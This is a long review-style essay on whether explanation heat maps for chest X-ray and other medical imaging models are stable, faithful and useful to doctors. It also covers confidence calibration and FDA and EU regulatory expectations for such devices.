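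However, these models' predictions for the same person were also unreliable, so the models were not reaching the same answer from different evidence. Even with 10,000 people, only 17 of 74 traits exceeded 0.5. These traits are much harder to predict from a scan than a pneumothorax.

The choice of importance measure may account for some of the instability. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (Chen, Ooi and colleagues, 2023) found that raw regression weights were much less reliable than Haufe-transformed weights, which reflect how strongly each feature varies with the model's output. If two features carry the same information, a regression can put the weight on either one, but both will vary with the output. Importance was also more reliable for traits that the models predicted more accurately.

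Results on other kinds of data are similar. In *Can we Agree?* (2023), SHAP values from fewer than 128 samples varied greatly, and explanations from different models converged as the number of samples increased. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* cites a study of lung cancer records in which SHAP and LIME became less consistent as class sizes became more unequal.

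In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) proved an upper limit on how much replacing one of *n* training images can change a gradient map's expected error. For a fixed number of training steps, the limit is proportional to 1/(n − 1), so it is about ten times as high with 100 images as with 1,000. The actual change may be smaller, and because the limit applies to an average over random seeds, two runs on the same images could still produce very different maps.

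### The missing experiment

*How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* added noise to the traits its models predicted and varied the training set from 250 to 4,450 people. For predicting age, 652 people with reliable measurements gave about the same accuracy as the full sample with moderately reliable ones. An imaging study could use the same design to test whether noisy labels and small training sets make heat maps less stable.

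Researchers could start with X-rays whose labels CT has confirmed and train networks on 360, 1,000 and 4,000 patients, with 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels wrong. Each of the 12 combinations needs about ten networks that differ only in their seed, and ten more trained on freshly drawn patients and errors. Researchers should train the whole set twice, once with random errors and once with errors concentrated in hard cases. Elangovan and Ting argue that stability depends on the attribution method as well as the model, so the experiment needs at least two methods. It should compare the networks' attribution maps for the same test patients, using maps of different patients as the baseline.

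*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) found, on tabular data, that learning rate, batch size and the number of epochs also affect the stability of explanations. Researchers would have to hold these settings constant or vary them deliberately.

The effect of label noise on stability is hard to separate from its effect on accuracy, because less accurate models may have less stable maps anyway. When half the patients are diseased, 1,000 labels with 20% random errors are equivalent to about 360 correct ones, by the rough formula given earlier. Networks trained on these two sets should produce equally stable maps if noise acts only by shrinking the dataset, so memorization is a likely cause if the noisy labels give less stable maps. Comparing each network's maps at its best epoch and its last would test this directly.

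### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the labels contain no information about the images. They shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, then trained networks until the networks reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. They then compared the explanation maps of these networks with those of networks trained on the true labels.

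Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. Many attributions in the Integrated Gradients maps changed sign, but the digit remained clearly visible.

The input image is visible in the Integrated Gradients maps here, as in the weight-randomization test. The digits are on a black background, so with a black baseline only the digit's pixels can receive attribution. Chaszczewicz (2023) cautions in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that the results of such tests depend on the combination of method, network and task. A method that fails on digits might do better on X-rays, which have fewer pure black pixels.

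The experiment still shows why a plausible map is not proof that the labels are correct. The visible shape can come from the image itself, even if the network has learned nothing true about the diagnosis. The methods whose maps did change are of limited help to a hospital that doubts its labels, because it has no correctly trained network whose maps it could use for comparison. Khanal and colleagues' results suggest that this problem extends to medical images. In their comparison, where up to 60% of the training labels were wrong, transformers pretrained without labels tended to produce clean maps centered on the lungs.

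### Uncertain models and unstable maps

A model's uncertainty might indicate that its explanation map is unstable. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) studied epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from having too little relevant training data. For images, they estimated it by running a network 50 times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varied.

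Their image experiment used 3,936 training photographs of tomato leaves, either healthy or with one of two diseases. They added noise to 100 test photographs and used SSIM to compare the maps before and after. As the noise increased, average uncertainty rose and average SSIM fell, with a rank correlation of −1.0 for both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

This perfect correlation doesn't establish that the most uncertain photographs had the least stable maps. It compares averages at seven noise levels, and anything that rises steadily with noise will correlate perfectly with anything that falls steadily. The paper's tests on tabular data are more convincing because the same amount of noise disturbed the SHAP values of the most uncertain third of cases much more than those of the least uncertain third, on all three datasets.

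The results suggest only a hypothesis about scarce medical data, because Mikriukov and colleagues changed the test images rather than the size of the training set, and didn't compare explanation maps from retrained networks. Uncertainty may also be least useful as a warning of unstable explanations when training data are scarce, which is when hospitals need it most. Of the four tabular datasets, the one with only 235 training cases had the weakest link between uncertainty and stability.

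Another tabular dataset, on wine quality, was the closest to medical data in having subjective labels. After the researchers set aside the most uncertain half of the wines, 73.5% of the remaining explanations were stable, compared with at least 99.6% for beans and rice. When they used a neural network and LIME instead, setting aside half the wines slightly lowered average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725.

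### Whether pretraining helps

In the experiment by Khanal and colleagues, the tissue maps of pretrained transformers barely changed as label noise increased. The networks had first learned to fill in hidden patches of the training images. This step uses no labels, so wrong labels cannot affect it. But the maps came from Attention Rollout, which leaves out the final classifier, so they could look steady even if label noise had badly distorted the classifier.

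*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) measured the similarity between Integrated Gradients maps from models trained on ordinary CheXpert images and maps from models trained on images containing an artificial shortcut. The maps remained highly similar for a model that learned from images and text, but not for convolutional networks. The experiment corrupted the images rather than the labels. It also computed the maps before fine-tuning, so later training on a few faulty labels could still change them.

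A network pretrained on everyday photographs can still produce explanation maps that differ between training runs. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned such a network on 2,400 skin photographs, with only the last layer starting from random weights, and showed examples of these differences.

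### What averaging can hide

Averaging the maps of several networks makes them more repeatable almost automatically. If maps from separately trained networks have a correlation of *r* with one another, the average of *K* maps and the average of *K* others have a correlation of about

K r / (1 + (K − 1) r)

With r = 0.4 and ten networks in each group, this is 4 / 4.6, or 0.87, although no single network has become more stable.

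Whether the average map is a valid explanation depends on which model makes the diagnosis. If the hospital uses an ensemble that averages the raw outputs of ten networks, the average of their Integrated Gradients maps is exactly the ensemble's map. If it uses only one of the ten, the average mostly describes the other nine. Suppose five networks detect pneumothorax by the chest drain and five by the edge of the lung. The average map shows both regions at half strength. Averaging the maps of another large group of networks would give much the same result, even though no single network uses both regions.

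*Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data* found reproducible but conflicting explanations in a study of gene activity. Averaging over several models made the lists of the 100 most important genes more reproducible. For convolutional networks, however, the averaged list shared no genes with the list before averaging or with the lists from a simpler type of network. Averaging changed little for the simpler type.

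Smoothing a single network's map involves a similar trade-off. SmoothGrad averages the maps from noisy copies of an image. Ye and Farnia proved that adding more noise to the copies lowers the upper bound on the smoothed map's instability but raises the upper bound on its distance from the original gradient map. Their experiments on everyday photographs showed the same trade-off. They suggest favoring stability when looking for general patterns and fidelity to the original map when investigating a model's mistakes. A doctor who wants to know why a model flagged one patient is closer to the second situation.

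Developers can also train networks to give consistent explanations. *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022) did this with an ensemble for tabular data, raising its consistency score from 0.024 to 0.101 on hospital records and from 0.123 to 0.445 on another dataset. But when training rewards agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the networks found a real sign of disease. Showing how many separately trained networks highlight each region would be more informative than an average map, which hides whether, for example, only five out of ten did so.

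## Whether a plausible or stable heat map shows that a diagnosis is right

A heat map can be stable even when the diagnosis is wrong, because separately trained networks can share a mistake and a map can stay unchanged while accuracy falls. A doctor who sees a single map has to judge it by its plausibility. If the bright area lies where the disease would be, the diagnosis seems more likely to be right. This holds only if maps usually highlight the disease when the model is right and look different when it is wrong.

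### How well heat maps locate disease

Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the first human benchmark for chest X-ray heat maps, set in 2022 by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren, Adriel Saporta and colleagues. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on X-rays from Stanford. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers then compared the second group's annotations, and heat maps from seven attribution methods, with the first two radiologists' outlines.

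All seven heat-map methods were worse than the radiologists at locating findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its hit rate was on average more than a quarter lower than theirs, and about two thirds lower for lung lesions. The methods did worst on findings that were small or irregularly shaped. A map could be poor even when the model's AUROC was high. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model had an AUROC of 0.97, but the map's brightest point fell on the device in only about 36% of cases.

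The radiologists had an advantage because they knew which findings were present before they marked them. Even so, Grad-CAM matched the reference outlines for consolidation better than the radiologists' marks did. Consolidation has vague edges, so two radiologists can easily outline it differently.

Chapagai and colleagues used 520 findings from this benchmark to test two networks of their own. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. With the DenseNet-121, the rate was 96.4% for an enlarged heart in images from the NIH but 5.3% for pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) in images from Hanoi.

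The result for an enlarged heart is less impressive than it looks, because the heart is always in about the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much of a localization score comes from position alone. He turned each heat map into a box, then moved the box without resizing it, by shifting it, placing it at random or centering it in the image. For an enlarged heart, one of these controls was right every time. Excluding enlarged hearts lowered the average score of class activation maps from 49.0% to 41.7%.

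Class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the best control on only two to four of seven findings in the NIH images and two of eight in the Stanford images. Three radiologists beat it on four to seven findings, so the test isn't impossibly strict.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a model that drafts radiology reports, objects to measuring heat maps by overlap on the grounds that a model can attend to the right region without tracing the edge of the lesion. Qiu's measurements partly support this. The typical box from a class activation map had 5.92 times the area of the radiologist's box, so its intersection over union could not exceed 1/5.92, or about 0.17, even if it was perfectly centered. But the maps also had a poor hit rate, which requires only one point in the right place.

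Some systems do much better. The Thai chest X-ray system in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* learned only from whole-image labels, yet its heat maps located 77.9% of lesions with an overlap of at least 0.5 and made an average of 0.58 wrong marks per image. It found 89.2% of lung opacities and 63.6% of pneumothoraces. A position control would show how much of this success comes from lesions appearing in their usual places.

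### Vision-language models and the average patient

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited the heat maps of four vision-language models on three public chest X-ray datasets and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax. According to a Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), the maps were no more accurate on typical cases than an anatomical template built from averaged data. On atypical cases, where the finding was far from its average position, two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma-4B, did locate it from the image.

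The atypical cases are more informative. A typical case is by definition close to the average, so the template will almost certainly do well on it, and even a model that located every lesion from the image could do only slightly better. A well-placed map on a typical case is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image, though the result doesn't prove that the models ignored it. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-4, which located findings with a fixed position well and those with a variable position poorly.

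The audit's principal investigator, Syed Faizan, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. This fits the audit's finding that localization got worse when the researchers withheld diagnostic information. If the models do work this way, one that wrongly diagnosed pneumonia would highlight the area where pneumonia usually appears.

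Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested more directly whether such maps show what drives the answer. Most of their maps came from attention weights, which control how much each part of the image contributes to the next word. They covered each of 256 patches of an X-ray with gray, one at a time, recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell, and compared the resulting occlusion map with the attention map.

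For three versions of MedGemma, the correlation between the two maps was between −0.17 and −0.05. On a second dataset it was about 0.06, which suggests that the maps were almost unrelated. Integrated Gradients did no better. One model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had very little effect for a heat map to explain.

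Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, which passed their localization tests. They conclude that the vision-language models' maps are at fault, not the tests. However, they report no occlusion correlation for the classifiers, so it is unclear how high a good classifier would have scored. The localization gap is also small. The DenseNet classifier hit the finding in 37.5% of cases, and the best method for MedGemma reached 51%.

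Hiding the disease in a chest X-ray often doesn't change a vision-language model's answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) covered the area that a radiologist had marked. Among the models that used the image at all, this changed only 17% to 28% of the answers. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere changed fewer, so the marked area had some influence. A doctor shown a heat map centered on the marked area would probably assume that it had determined the answer.

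### Testing heat maps as an error signal

*XBench* (2025), a benchmark of vision-language models on 36 diseases, found a strong correlation between how well a model recognizes disease and how well its heat maps locate it. This correlation is across models, so it doesn't show whether heat maps can help a doctor tell which of a single model's outputs are wrong, a task called failure detection.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps help detect wrong diagnoses at a new hospital. They examined 303,768 decisions by each of two networks, each decision covering one finding on one X-ray, at the NIH, which supplied the training images, and at outside hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flagged findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

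To measure plausibility without knowing where the disease was, they used a ratio called anatomical enrichment:

E = share of the map's brightness inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the brightness, E is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1.

They measured confidence by the margin, the distance between the model's probability *p* and the operating threshold *t* on a logarithmic scale:

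margin = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[t / (1 − t)]

With a threshold of 0.10, a probability of 0.30 gives a margin of 1.35. A second measure of confidence was how little the score changed when the program mirrored the X-ray.

The table shows how well each signal separated the DenseNet-121's correct flags from its wrong ones. The first two rows give the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. The last row gives the change in this probability from adding enrichment to a detector that already used both measures of confidence.

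| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Margin alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The researchers fitted the combined detector on half of the NIH patients, as a vendor would before delivery. For the transformer, enrichment alone scored between 0.52 and 0.54, and adding it to the detector changed the result by less than 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

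A class activation map only redistributes the model's score over the image, so a confident false alarm must have strong evidence somewhere. That evidence was nearly always in the chest, which made wrong flags look plausible. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet-121's flags had an E below 1.

### Why the relation reversed between hospitals

Enrichment carried some information in Hanoi, but adding it made the detector worse. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often than others with the same confidence, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, such flags were right more often. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, so Grad-CAM did not cause the shift.

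Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from the mix of findings. Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 flags for an enlarged heart, all with concentrated maps, and 100 for pleural thickening, all with diffuse maps. At one hospital, 70 of the heart flags and 30 of the pleural thickening flags are correct. A random correct flag then has a more concentrated map than a random wrong one with probability 0.70, counting ties as half. If the two success rates are swapped at another hospital, the probability is 0.30. Within each finding, the map doesn't help distinguish correct flags from wrong ones at either hospital.

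The real data fit this account. Within single findings, the DenseNet-121's median result was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance. Label noise may also have contributed at the NIH, because flags that were counted as wrong but marked real disease would have maps like those of correct flags.

Refitting the detector with local labels removed the harm in Hanoi but did not improve the detection of wrong flags at any site. It did improve the detection of missed findings. At Stanford, the gains were 0.030 for the DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi the gain was 0.024 for the DenseNet-121. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than true negatives, probably because the model had found real evidence that fell just short of the threshold. Detecting missed findings this way requires a map for every finding that the model did not flag, which hospitals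 don't normally display.

The worst effect of moving to a new hospital was also an increase in missed findings. At Stanford, the DenseNet-121 caught only one of the 121 edema cases with its NIH threshold, and the transformer caught none. The DenseNet-121's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136. A doctor inspecting the heat maps of flagged findings would not have noticed these misses, because a missed finding has no heat map.

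The study's main weakness is its coarse measure of plausibility. The chest region contains nearly everything a radiologist would mark, so a map centered on the wrong lung, or on a chest drain, counts as plausible. A radiologist might notice such errors, but the researchers did not run a reader study. They note that other signals, such as disagreement between attribution methods, might work better. Some results rest on few patients, and the local refitting was an exploratory analysis added later.

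Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, used a finer measure and reached a similar conclusion. They compared 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three networks with boxes drawn by radiologists in Hanoi. When a network predicted the wrong disease, its map still covered real abnormalities more than expected by chance, so the mistake could not be detected from the map's location. Among the findings that one network missed, 51.4% had a map that marked the right area.

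A poor map doesn't prove that a diagnosis is wrong, either. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which four models all answered a question correctly, but the weaker models' maps spread over broad, less specific areas.

### Training a model to produce better maps

When heat maps miss the lesion, developers can change the model's training so that the maps highlight it more often. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also makes the maps more faithful in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumor, and kept each patient's slices together.

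Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency adds a term to the loss. The term is lower when the heat map of a flipped or cropped image matches the original map after the same flip or crop, and when different images have different maps. Training does not use the tumor outlines, so any improvement in localization is a side effect.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
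| Brightest point inside the tumor | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of brightness inside the tumor | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Score for removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of localization improved, but of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that a gain in localization should not count as a gain in faithfulness.

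A network may classify a tumor correctly while its heat map highlights other areas, in part because it may use evidence from outside the tumor. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in this dataset, the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice can reveal the tumor type. With ordinary training, the network classified 94.9% of pituitary tumors correctly, but the heat map's brightest point was inside the tumor in only 7.1% of cases. If the network relies on the surroundings, a faithful map should highlight them, and a map that moved into the tumor without any change in the evidence the network used would be less faithful.

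The architecture makes such a shift possible because each cell in the last layer draws on a wide area of the image. A network trained to brighten the cells over the tumor could therefore carry evidence from the surroundings into them. This applies even more to methods that train directly on lesion outlines, because they reward a bright lesion wherever the evidence comes from.

The faithfulness scores are hard to interpret, however. For meningioma, the baseline's insertion and deletion areas were both high (0.96 and 0.69), and for pituitary tumors both were low (0.43 and 0.07). This would happen if the network tended to classify any heavily altered image as a meningioma. Removing pixels in random order would show how much of each score came from this tendency. The added term was meant to make the maps more consistent, but the study did not measure whether it did. The study also used only one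 random seed.

Qiu found a similar trade-off without retraining. He multiplied a class activation map by a second map that marks areas where an X-ray differs from those of other patients. When he compared boxes of matched area, the combined map overlapped better with radiologists' boxes than class activation maps or Grad-CAM did, but it was the least faithful of the three in an occlusion test. The second map comes from a separate network that has no part in the diagnosis, so it can highlight a lesion that the classifier never used.

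### How heat maps affect doctors

Doctors may not catch the errors that an automatic measure misses. In a 2024 study in the journal *Radiology*, 220 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice presented as coming from an AI system. When the advice came with a local explanation, which marks the relevant part of the image, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time if the advice was correct and 23.6% if it was wrong.

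The marked image clearly didn't protect physicians from bad advice. These two figures alone don't show that the image made them less accurate, because physicians also follow wrong advice that has no explanation, and the cases with wrong advice may have been harder. The figures do show how much physicians' accuracy depends on the model's. If physicians behaved this way in practice, they would be right in about 86% of cases with a model that is right in 90%, and in about 72% with a model that is right in 70%.

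A 2023 trial in *JAMA* tested explanations where they should help most, when a model is systematically biased. According to Chapagai and colleagues' summary, showing clinicians the explanations did not offset the harm the biased model did to their diagnoses.

Doctors' ratings of heat maps can also differ from automatic measures. In the Hyderabad audit, MAIRA-2's maps overlapped best with the areas radiologists had marked, but two radiologists who reviewed 124 cases rated MedGemma's maps higher. The researchers suggest that a broader map may be more useful because radiologists also examine the tissue around a lesion. That may be true, but a broad map is also more likely to cover the lesion by chance, and doctors have less reason to object to it when the model has made a mistake.

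Written explanations can mislead as well. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* that the reasoning vision-language models write out often sounds plausible without reflecting how they reached the answer.

### Confidence as the alternative

Chapagai and colleagues found that confidence was the most reliable sign of an error at every site. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags were wrong. The error rate was 42.1% among the half with the largest margins and 50.3% among the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, choosing flags by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping them all.

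This is a modest success, because more than four in ten of the confident flags in Hanoi were still false alarms. Discarding the less confident half would also have lost 168 of the 504 correct flags, so it is better to check those flags than to delete them. The margin also depends on the operating threshold. If the threshold is badly placed for a new hospital, as it was for edema at Stanford, the margins are off by the same amount.

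A classifier's confidence comes directly from its score, but a vision-language model usually has to generate a confidence rating in words or numbers, and that rating may be inaccurate. RadLE 2.0, a test published in July 2026 by a laboratory at Ashoka University in India, evaluates these ratings. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models each diagnosed 200 cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, and a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number. The models could also answer "I don't know" for zero points.

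The maximum was 2,000 points, or ten per case. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 55% right would score 200, because 110 correct answers earn 1,100 points and 90 wrong ones lose 900. If it output "I don't know" in half of the cases it got wrong, it would score 650 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

Radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, almost as accurate as the radiologists, but scored fewer points than Claude Fable 5. Several leading models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight models and those built for medicine did worse because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

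Accuracy has improved quickly since September 2025, when *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the test. The best model was then right in about 30% of cases and radiologists in 83%. The newer results show that a model can approach radiologists in accuracy and still assess its own answers poorly.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a report-drafting model trained with reinforcement learning to rate the reliability of its own reports. The average gap between its stated confidence and the measured quality of the reports fell from 0.310 to 0.034, while report quality stayed about the same. Rating individual sentences was harder, although those ratings would be more useful to a radiologist editing a draft.

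Calibration can't fix a model that doesn't use the X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues found that low confidence identifies answers without a basis in the image only if the model uses the image. A model that answers from the wording of the question can give high-confidence answers, often correct ones, for reasons unrelated to the patient.

### Finding shortcuts during development

Heat maps are more useful to developers, who can search hundreds of them for patterns. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), which describes a system for sorting chest X-rays by urgency, experts graded 116 heat maps and rated 54.3% as good or perfect. Another 26.7% missed the disease altogether, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other devices.

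One heat map that highlights a pacemaker could be an accident. But if such accidents affected 5% of maps, about six of the 116 would miss in this way, and the experts counted 31. A developer who sees this pattern has a specific suspicion to test, which they could not have got from an AUROC. The pattern can be useful even if the individual maps are imprecise, and nobody has to diagnose a patient from any one of them.

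The maps alone don't prove that the system relies on the devices. They were made from attention weights, which were almost unrelated to the image regions that determined the output in the vision-language models that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested. The developer can check by covering the devices and seeing whether the scores change, or by comparing the system's sensitivity in patients with and without a device.

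Clean heat maps don't rule out a shortcut. If sicker patients are X-rayed on a portable machine, the image features that reveal the machine may be spread across the whole chest, so a map highlighting them would look plausible.

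## What to check before a hospital uses a model, and whether explanations need their own check

A hospital usually buys a finished model and cannot retrain it or look at its weights. It learns about the model from the company's evidence and from tests on its own patients.

### What regulators ask of companies

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a nonbinding FDA draft, describes the evidence the agency wants from companies. The FDA gave the final version a lower priority for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

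In the draft, the FDA asks each company how it established the reference standard, how uncertain that standard is and how it handled unclear cases. If clinicians supplied the diagnoses, the company should state how many took part, what information they had, how much their diagnoses varied and how it settled disagreements. A hospital would learn from the answers, for example, whether "atelectasis" refers to a finding on the image or a statement in the report. The two often disagreed in the Cambridge data.

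The FDA also recommends keeping test data away from the developers and generally collecting the data from hospitals that supplied no development data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It says companies should report confidence intervals and break down the results by sex, age, race, disease severity, hospital and equipment. But unless a company makes a specific claim about a group, it doesn't need to test enough patients from that group for a statistically reliable result, so a hospital that treats many of these patients may learn little from the company's result for them.

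Buyers should also check what "validation" means in a vendor's claims. AI developers often use the word for the data they tune a model on, while the FDA reserves it for evidence that the finished device works as intended. A high validation score in a brochure may therefore come from data used to tune the model.

The draft calls for less on heat maps. Under the draft, companies should describe any heat map that users can turn on or off and how it might affect users' decisions, and the labeling should explain any visualization that adds context to the output. A company could do all this without showing that its maps are stable or faithful. The FDA also wants evidence that users understand the information a device gives them, but a doctor can understand what a heat map is meant to show even when the map is wrong.

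FDA guidance consists of recommendations, so Elangovan and Ting overstate it when they write that it requires explainability in proportion to clinical risk. The document they cite, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is about planned changes to a model. A company can describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time, so a hospital's model can change without a new FDA review.

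The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI software for cancer diagnosis as high-risk, as Fotopoulos (2026) notes in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*. Companies must manage risks throughout the product's life and meet requirements on transparency, human oversight and robustness, in addition to getting the certification the EU already requires for medical devices. Hospitals must also be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and Fotopoulos considers it an open question whether today's opaque models allow this. Knowing how often a model's flags are wrong may help a doctor interpret them more than a heat map would.

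Models that draft reports need a different kind of test, because nobody can try every possible input. The FDA (2026) published a non-binding discussion paper on these models in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering two stages of testing, based on how clinicians are trained. Companies would first test a model's knowledge, safety and communication on benchmarks, then confirm that it works under real or realistic clinical conditions.

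### How rarely anyone tests the explanations

FDA-cleared devices differ considerably in how they explain their outputs, according to Elangovan and Ting's summary of *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024). A hospital comparing two products therefore can't assume that both offer the same kind of explanation, or that both come with evidence that their explanations work.

Published research offers limited help. Fotopoulos reviewed 371 studies of explainable AI in cancer imaging from 2017 to 2024, and only 193 (52%) included any check of their explanations. The rate was 77% for mammography, 72% for ultrasound, 45% for CT and 43% for MRI. The review left out studies that mentioned explainability only in passing, so the rate for cancer imaging as a whole is probably lower.

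In 104 studies, the most common check was to ask experts or users, who usually judged whether an explanation looked reasonable. This tests the explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model. Another 74 studies combined several kinds of check. Only ten relied on numerical measures, and most of those measures, such as AUROC, assess the model's predictions rather than its explanations.

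There is also little evidence on the devices themselves. Fotopoulos cites a systematic review of 717 FDA-authorized radiology devices, of which only 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively, on patients recruited for the purpose, and only 56 (8%) had been tested with a human user.

### A framework for scoring explanations

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), some of them affiliated with the FDA, propose a more systematic approach in *Evaluating explainability*. Elangovan and Ting describe it as a framework with four dimensions. For each dimension, the table gives a measure that could serve as its score and one way that score can mislead.

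| Dimension | What it covers | Possible score | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the explanation stays stable when the image changes slightly | Rank correlation between maps before and after adding noise | A map that never changes scores perfectly |
| Plausibility | Whether it matches the known truth, where available | Share of maps whose brightest point is inside an expert's outline | A fixed point can hit an enlarged heart |
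| Fidelity | Whether it matches how the model works | Fall in the model's score when the bright area is covered | The covered image may look unlike any in the training data |
| Usefulness | Whether it improves clinicians' performance | Doctors' accuracy with and without the map | An average gain can hide harm when the model is wrong |

Usefulness is the quality of an explanation that matters most directly to patients, but it depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the explanation. Suppose a heat map raises doctors' accuracy from 90% to 94% when the model is right and lowers it from 50% to 30% when the model is wrong. If the model is right in 90% of cases, the map raises doctors' overall accuracy from 86% to 87.6%. If the model is right in 70% of cases, the same map lowers their overall accuracy from 78% to 74.8%. A heat map that helps doctors in a company's reader study may therefore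 make them less accurate at a hospital where the model performs worse.

Elangovan and Ting object that the framework tests consistency only within a single attribution method. They would extend it to changes of method, because an attribution map that is stable under noise can still change after a software update.

### Whether explanations need a separate check

Elangovan and Ting want regulators to treat the attribution method as part of the device. A company that advertises explanations would name the method in its submission and repeat its tests if it changed the method. Regulators would also monitor whether hospitals receive the method that the company tested. Elangovan and Ting want research papers to report stability results from at least two methods with different mathematical foundations.

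The researchers argue that one well-chosen explanation method isn't enough, because there is no accepted way to match methods to networks and Grad-CAM is common in medical imaging mainly by convention. This is a good argument against a developer who claims that a model's explanations are stable in general. It matters less to a hospital whose doctors see maps from only one method. Naming that method and retesting after a change would help the hospital more than results for a method it doesn't use.

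They also want benchmarks to penalize models whose stability score *S* varies across a set of *m* attribution methods, measured by

variance = (1/m) Σ (S − average S)²

In the paper's own experiment, the variance in overlap scores between the two explanation methods was 0.0045 for InceptionV3, 0.0046 for ResNet50V2 and 0.00002 for DenseNet201. InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 have almost the same variance, although ResNet50V2 had much lower overlap scores under both methods. A network that scored 0.1 with every method would get a perfect variance of zero, so a benchmark would also have to report the overlap scores.

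In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explanation methods can reassure a doctor about an individual decision, and they prefer rigorous internal and external validation. Elangovan and Ting cite the paper among works that treat trustworthy explanations as a prerequisite for clinical adoption, but Ghassemi and colleagues caution against making explainability a requirement.

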